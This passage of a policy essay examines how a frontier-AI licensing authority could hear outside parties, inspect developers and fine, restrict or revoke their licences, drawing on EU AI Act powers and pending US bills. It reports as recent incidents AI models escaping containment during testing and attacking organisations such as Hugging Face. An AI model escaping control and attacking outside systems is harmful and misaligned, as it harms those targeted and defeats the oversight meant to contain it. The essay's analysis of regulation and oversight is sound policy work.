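Space-launch law offers third parties much less. A company that is refused a licence or loses one can get a hearing, but people who live near the launch site mostly have to make their views known through environmental reviews. On 29 July 2026 the FAA proposed waiving some of those reviews to speed up licensing, according to Akin's *Space Law Regulation and Policy Update* (2026). The change could leave these residents with little protection beyond insurance.

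An AI authority could hear organisations that represent exposed groups, such as hospitals, electricity companies and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. It could not use a 50-mile rule to decide whom to hear, because a model can harm computers anywhere, and hearing everyone who might suffer would take too long. Some of the organisations would need money for experts. Canada's nuclear regulator already helps pay for outsiders to participate.

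Another difficulty is that a public hearing about a model's hacking ability could help criminals. The NRC has let approved participants see sensitive security information if they promise to protect it. An AI authority could do the same and publish a summary for everyone else. Outsiders would not need access to a model's weights to point out that a plan to contain it relied on software with a known flaw.

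### Complaints and lawsuits after the licence

Some dangers appear only after the authority has granted a licence. Under the 1977 US law on surface coal mining, outsiders can report them. If a person's information gives federal officials reason to believe that a mine is breaking the rules, and the state does not deal with the problem within 10 days, the officials must inspect the mine. The person who reported the problem may accompany the inspector.

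An AI authority would need to act faster. An authority with this duty could have ordered every licensed developer to check its logs on the day Hugging Face announced the break-in, four days before OpenAI found evidence against its own models. The licence could also require a developer to tell victims promptly what its models had done and to preserve the records, which would meet part of Hugging Face's request. Officials would have to screen complaints, because a developer's rivals might file false ones.

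A duty to consider complaints achieves little if officials can ignore them. Anyone may ask the NRC to suspend a nuclear licence, but courts have generally declined to review its refusals. They follow *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which prisoners asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in executions, and the Supreme Court held that judges should normally leave such enforcement decisions to the agency. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Court added that judges can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action.

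Whether outsiders could enforce an AI statute would therefore depend on its wording. A judge could order an authority to carry out a specific duty, such as inspecting within 48 hours of receiving credible evidence of an escape, but a duty to "protect the public from dangerous models" would be too vague. The person suing would also have to show an actual or imminent injury of their own. Hugging Face could have done so in July, but a hospital that only feared an attack might fail. The authority need not apply that test in its own hearings, so it could hear people whom a federal court would turn away.

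### The cost of delay

All of this takes time, and a hearing before release takes the most. A developer that expects to earn $2 billion a year from a model would lose about $330 million in sales during a 60-day wait. In the coverage example, the model's expected harm is only $170,000 a year, so the lost sales would far outweigh the benefit of a hearing. For the model discussed earlier with $10 billion of expected harm, the wait would be worthwhile if the hearing had more than about a 3.3% chance of preventing that harm. This comparison counts only lost sales, although customers would also go without a useful product.

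Opponents could also use hearings to exhaust a developer, and a competitor might pay them to do it. Requiring specific, supported objections would remove many weak cases at the start. Fixed deadlines would also help. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Eighteen months would be far too long for an AI model, but the authority could save time by collecting written objections while it ran its own tests and hearing only those that might change its decision.

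The authority would best hold its fullest hearing when a company applies for its company licence, because containment, insurance and complaint handling concern the whole company. It could examine these every few years without delaying each new model. A model with unusually dangerous abilities might still justify a separate hearing. A model can stay in use while inspectors investigate complaints about it, unless the evidence is serious enough for an emergency order.

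## How licence conditions are enforced

A condition that requires insurance or safe testing protects outsiders only if the authority can detect when a company breaks it and stop the violation. Regulators usually begin with the mildest sanction likely to work, because harsher ones can hurt customers and take longer to defend in court.

| Step | Evidence the authority needs | The company's main rights | Main weakness |
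|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unlicensed training | Records of chips, electricity or cloud computing, or a tip from staff | Usually a warrant before a search | From outside, training looks like other heavy computing |
| Inspecting | Often none, if the licence allows routine visits | Limits on what inspectors may see, and protection of trade secrets | Too few qualified inspectors |
| Warning | Signs of a breach | A chance to explain or correct it | The company promises to improve and then delays |
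| Fining | Proof of a breach | Notice of the case, a hearing and an appeal | The breach can earn more than the fine costs |
| Restricting | Good reason to think that one model or use is dangerous | Written reasons, and a hearing before or soon after | The danger may lie outside the restricted part |
| Suspending | A serious breach or an urgent danger | A chance to put things right, unless the danger is urgent | Officials worry about customers |
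| Revoking | Repeated or deliberate serious breaches | A full hearing and an appeal | The company may not believe the threat |
| Prosecuting | Proof of a crime beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal trial | It is hard to show that any one person intended the offence |

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules on these steps. Its AI Act doesn't require a licence, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict them and fine their developers.

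### Detecting unlicensed training

A large training run is hard to hide physically. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months, running at 40% of their top speed. With cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes use. The chip sellers and the electricity company would have records of a project that size.

Those records show where the computing happens but not what it is for. A company with 320,000 chips could train the model on a tenth of them while the rest served customers, and its electricity bill would look much the same. A developer could also rent 3,200 chips from each of 10 cloud providers, none of which would see the whole project. An authority would need to combine the providers' records, and the law would first have to require the providers to keep them. U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 leaves this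 for later. It would require the Energy Secretary's plan for permanent oversight to outline proposals for continuous, automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing.

Employees may be the best source of evidence because they know what the chips are used for. If 200 people knew about an illegal training run and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%, provided they decided independently. The chance would be much lower if they all feared the same employer. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

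### Inspecting a licensed company

US officials normally need a warrant to search a business that refuses them entry. The Supreme Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but it said in 2015 that it had recognised only four, including mining and firearms sales. An AI licensing law could make consent to inspections a licence condition. In case that condition is challenged in court, the law could also give inspectors a quick way to get a warrant.

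The AI Act's rules on evaluations, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92*, let the AI Office test a model when a developer's documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate large-scale risks. When the Office requests access, it must state the legal basis, its reasons and a deadline.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors demand a model's weights, its source code, access to the computers that run it, and any access that the developer's own staff have. Inspectors can also make the developer switch off logs of their activity. This keeps the test questions secret, but it removes a record that investigators might need if the weights leaked during the inspection, so the inspectors should keep a secure log of their own.

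A developer can object that an outside expert isn't independent. The Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. That rule may exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models, and qualified evaluators are already scarce, according to Tech Policy Press. The AI Office has few specialists of its own. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

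### Warnings and fines

Many breaches need only a warning. The US Administrative Procedure Act usually requires an agency to warn a company in writing of what it did wrong, and give it a chance to comply, before suspending or revoking its licence. The agency can skip this step if the breach was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

A warning works better if the company's response becomes binding. The European Commission's *Article 93* describes a "structured dialogue", in which a developer can offer to reduce a large-scale risk. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and end the case, but it can reopen the case if the developer does not keep its commitment.

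If a warning fails, the authority can fine the company. The proposed and existing penalties differ widely. S. 2938 sets a minimum daily fine but no maximum. The Office of Rep. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act gives a much higher maximum for breaches of emergency orders than for breaches of the transparency and verification rules. The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to a share of the developer's worldwide turnover. Sanders and Casar want a "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. The table applies each penalty to a single year-long breach by a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

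| Law or bill | Penalty | Cost to the company | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | At least $365 million | At least 0.7% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Up to $10 million per violation per day | Up to $3.65 billion | Up to 7.3% |
| FRONTIER Act, transparency and verification | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $365 million | Up to 0.7% |
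| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1.5 billion | Up to 3% |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "Corporate death penalty", and up to 20 years in prison for individuals | The whole company | Not applicable |

The FRONTIER Act's largest penalty is unlikely in practice. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, so a company could defy the orders for a full year only if the Secretary of Commerce renewed the final order three times. Without a renewal, the most it could owe for a single violation is $1.35 billion.

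How well these fines would deter a developer depends on how much it earns from the breach. A model with $2 billion in annual sales brings in about $5.5 million a day. A developer that released it without joining S. 2938's testing programme could pay the minimum fine and still keep $4.5 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day would exceed the model's sales. The European maximum would also exceed them if the breach were short, but it doesn't grow with time, so sales would overtake it after about nine months. To keep the breach from becoming profitable, the Commission would have to restrict the model before then.

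Flat daily fines are also hardest on small companies. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would owe at least $365 million under S. 2938 for a year-long breach, about 18 times its revenue, and would go bankrupt. In the EU it would owe at most €15 million. A fine set as a percentage of revenue is fairer, but it may be too small to deter a start-up that has little revenue and a dangerous model.

The Commission can impose a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer may then see the evidence, although only named outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each new investigative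 step restarts this period, up to a limit of 10 years.

An American authority might need to go to court before it could fine a company. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine someone for fraud without a jury trial. The ruling depended on how closely the offence resembled traditional fraud, so it might not apply to a breach such as failing to keep test logs. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who choose to take part could also seek fines for breaches of the transparency and verification rules. That would give the public some protection if the federal government were lenient with a favoured company.

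### Restricting and suspending a licence

A restriction can stop the dangerous activity and leave the rest of the business alone. For example, the authority could forbid a developer to test hacking models on computers connected to the internet but let it keep offering its chatbot. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to limit a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is formally a request, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

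The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. It needs only evidence that appears to show a breach (a *prima facie* finding) and an urgent risk of serious damage. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the 2026 regulation sets no maximum length for these measures. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a passage that gives developers the procedural rights in an earlier EU law on product safety. These rights include written reasons and, unless the matter is too urgent, at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect.

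A regulator can punish a large company without interrupting its service by limiting its growth. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve forbade the bank to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017. Customers kept their accounts, but the limit hurt shareholders every year until the Federal Reserve lifted it in June 2025. An AI authority could similarly let a developer keep selling its current models but forbid it to train new ones until it had fixed its security. A frontier developer that trained no new models for a year would fall behind its competitors, so it would have a strong reason to cooperate.

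A growth limit would not help if the current models were the problem. The authority would then have to suspend them. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed that a developer can switch off a popular model quickly. But Anthropic still had other models to offer its customers, and suspending the company's entire licence would remove those as well.

### Revoking the licence of a company with a billion users

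Revocation deters a company only if the company believes the authority would go through with it. If a developer has a billion users, and each loses $10 a month in value during a three-month search for a replacement, revocation costs users $30 billion. An authority that weighed costs and benefits would revoke the licence only if leaving the developer in business threatened greater harm, and the developer could work that out.

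Governments have already backed away from a similar threat. In 2012 HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through its American bank. If convicted, the bank could have lost its US charter. Prosecutors settled for $1.9 billion instead. In 2016 a congressional committee's staff found that senior officials had overruled a recommendation to prosecute because they feared the effect on the financial system.

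Revoking a licence is practical when customers can keep their service, as British energy regulation shows. When a small supplier fails, the regulator, Ofgem, can revoke its licence and direct another supplier to take its customers without interrupting their gas and electricity. Ofgem did this more than 20 times in 2021. Bulb, with about 1.5 million customers, was too large for this method. In November 2021 a court put it under a special administrator, who kept it running with government money until Octopus Energy took over the customers in December 2022.

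These suppliers failed because they ran out of money, not because they broke safety rules. They also all sold the same energy through the same pipes and wires, whereas businesses often build products around one AI model and would have to rewrite and retest them to use another. Ordinary chatbot users could switch much more easily. But competitors might not have enough chips to serve a billion new users at once, so an administrator would probably have to keep the old company's data centres running.

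An administrator is most useful when the danger comes from the company's managers. The administrator could replace them, keep the safe models available and sell the business. The Australian state of Victoria used a milder version in 2021, after an inquiry found the operator of Melbourne's Crown casino unfit to hold its licence. The state appointed a special manager with power to direct the company for two years. It chose not to cancel the licence immediately, partly to protect employees and other businesses, and in 2024 the regulator let Crown keep it. If an AI model is dangerous, a new manager doesn't make it safe, and a competitor that bought it would have the same dangerous model.

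A licence could require each large developer to keep a continuity plan explaining how customers could retrieve their data, which other models could replace the company's own, and who would guard the weights. The largest American banks already have to write "living wills" that explain how regulators could close them without a wider crisis. If a good plan reduced the interruption from three months to a week, the cost to users in the earlier example would fall from $30 billion to about $2.3 billion. That would make the threat of revocation far more believable, so a developer might prefer a plan that looks thorough but wouldn't work. The authority should therefore rehearse parts of the plan, such as moving a sample of customers to another provider.

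### Prosecution and dissolution

Criminal penalties can send the people who make a company's decisions to prison, whereas fines fall on its shareholders. Under the FRONTIER Act, wilfully breaking an emergency order would be a crime. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further, with up to 20 years in prison for anyone who tried to violate or get around its bans. Sanders and Casar compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

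An executive who secretly trained a banned model would be easy to prosecute. A case like the Hugging Face break-in would be much harder, because several of OpenAI's staff might each have missed one warning without intending any harm. The bill's broad definitions also make long sentences harder to justify, since an engineer should not risk 20 years in prison over an honest disagreement about whether a model counts as superintelligent.

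Dissolving a company risks an error that cannot be reversed. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation into the energy company Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies, and nearly all of its 28,000 American employees left. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had no business left to restore.

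A dissolved AI company would also leave behind its model weights, which creditors might want to sell because they could be its most valuable asset. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but the sponsors' summary doesn't cover what would happen to a company's less capable models. An authority could keep those models from unsafe buyers only if the law let it approve or reject their sale.

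### The European Commission's powers

All developers of general-purpose models on the EU market must keep certain documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the press release reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Act applies to these companies wherever they are based.

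A developer can release a model without the Commission's consent, so European law does not create a full licensing system. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers should go ahead only if they themselves judge a model's risks acceptable. The law does resemble a licensing system in that officials supervise the company, and the Commission can remove a model after its release.

The incidents of summer 2026 are the first serious test of these powers. One was OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said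 the office's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping control. An alert from this panel can lead to an official evaluation of a model.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was studying the answers. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any EU-based organisation.

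### Whether testing before release is exempt

Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Another exemption covers models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research. Some lawyers think the Commission has no power over the summer's incidents because they happened during tests.

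People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument assumes that a developer's duties cover a model's whole life. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission considers the large initial training run to be the start of that life. A developer that sells a model in Europe would then have to show that it had also managed the risks before release. But if this applied to every model, the exemption for testing would have little effect.

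*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) suggests a way to reconcile the provisions. Testing before anyone uses a model would be exempt, but the Act would apply once a company's staff used the model in their work, unless the model's only purpose was scientific research. Pistillo accepts that the question is open. Putting a system into service means supplying it for use "in the Union", so a company that used a model only in its California offices could also argue that the Act did not apply. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is exempt.

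The exemption for testing before release may apply differently to the two models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public two days before the attack reached its peak. If the model was on sale in Europe by then, OpenAI can hardly describe the later part of the attack as testing before release. The prototype that led the attack never went on sale, so the exemption is a much better defence for it. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase more naturally describes a planned trial outside the laboratory than an unintended escape.

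Timing is another difficulty for the Commission. The duties have applied since August 2025, but it could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Because EU law forbids retroactive penalties, the Commission would be safer basing any fine on failings that continued into August 2026, or on any false or incomplete answers to its later requests.

The same gap may affect the reporting of future incidents. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required OpenAI to report the July attack but might not require developers to report similar incidents. California's law on frontier AI avoids some of this uncertainty by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

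### Foreign developers and copied weights

A law that applies to a foreign developer can still be hard to enforce. An authority can fine a company that has local offices, bank accounts or customers, and can threaten to exclude it from the market. A developer that has none of these and gives its model away can ignore the fine. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) argues that Europe already has this problem, where developers of open models declare their own compliance and the authorities can't verify it.

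The authority could instead forbid local businesses, such as banks and hospitals, from using an unlicensed foreign model and order local cloud providers not to host it. Most established companies would obey these orders, but criminals would ignore them.

Revoking a licence also does little about weights that people have already downloaded. If 100,000 people had copies and 99% of them obeyed an order to delete the files, 1,000 people would still have the weights and could make more copies. The authority could still punish the developer and stop its next release.

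### Companies that withdraw from a country

A developer may also respond to a national licence by leaving. British ministers take this possibility seriously because Britain depends on American and Chinese models. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a law regulating frontier AI could mean Britain had "lost access to the frontier models". He said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no country could pass such a law alone. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials also fear Britain's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

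Reynolds's own government had already sought some power over foreign developers in October, when it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The developer of a model used by an energy company or data centre could count as a critical supplier and come under the law. The clause doesn't necessarily contradict Reynolds, because a power to demand tests from some suppliers is narrower than a duty on every frontier developer to test before release, though a company that objected to compulsory testing could object to either.

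Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no law on frontier AI, so its 7% must have other causes, such as privacy law or developers' decisions to launch at home first. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a better guide to what stricter rules might add, though the EU also has other technology laws that Britain lacks. The figures don't suggest that developers would abandon Britain. Even a short delay can matter for security, because British companies would have to wait for models that help them find flaws in their software.

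The cost of meeting a licence condition would rarely drive a large developer away. Suppose the company with $50 billion in revenue makes $500 million a year in profit in Britain, and a licence costs it $50 million a year. It would still earn $450 million a year by staying. But if Britain could fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion, the company would do better to leave if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 30% each year. Clear duties and a chance to correct mistakes would keep that risk low for a company that meant to comply.

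Countries can also make withdrawal less attractive by acting together, because developers would find it much harder to leave Britain, the EU and Canada at once than Britain alone. Shared tests would reduce the cost of staying. If five countries each required their own $20 million evaluation, a developer would pay $100 million. If they accepted one another's results, it would pay little more than $20 million, and each country could still decide whether to grant the licence. But Tech Policy Press notes that regulators have not agreed on methods, so an authority in Ottawa could not easily reuse a test report written for the EU's AI Office.
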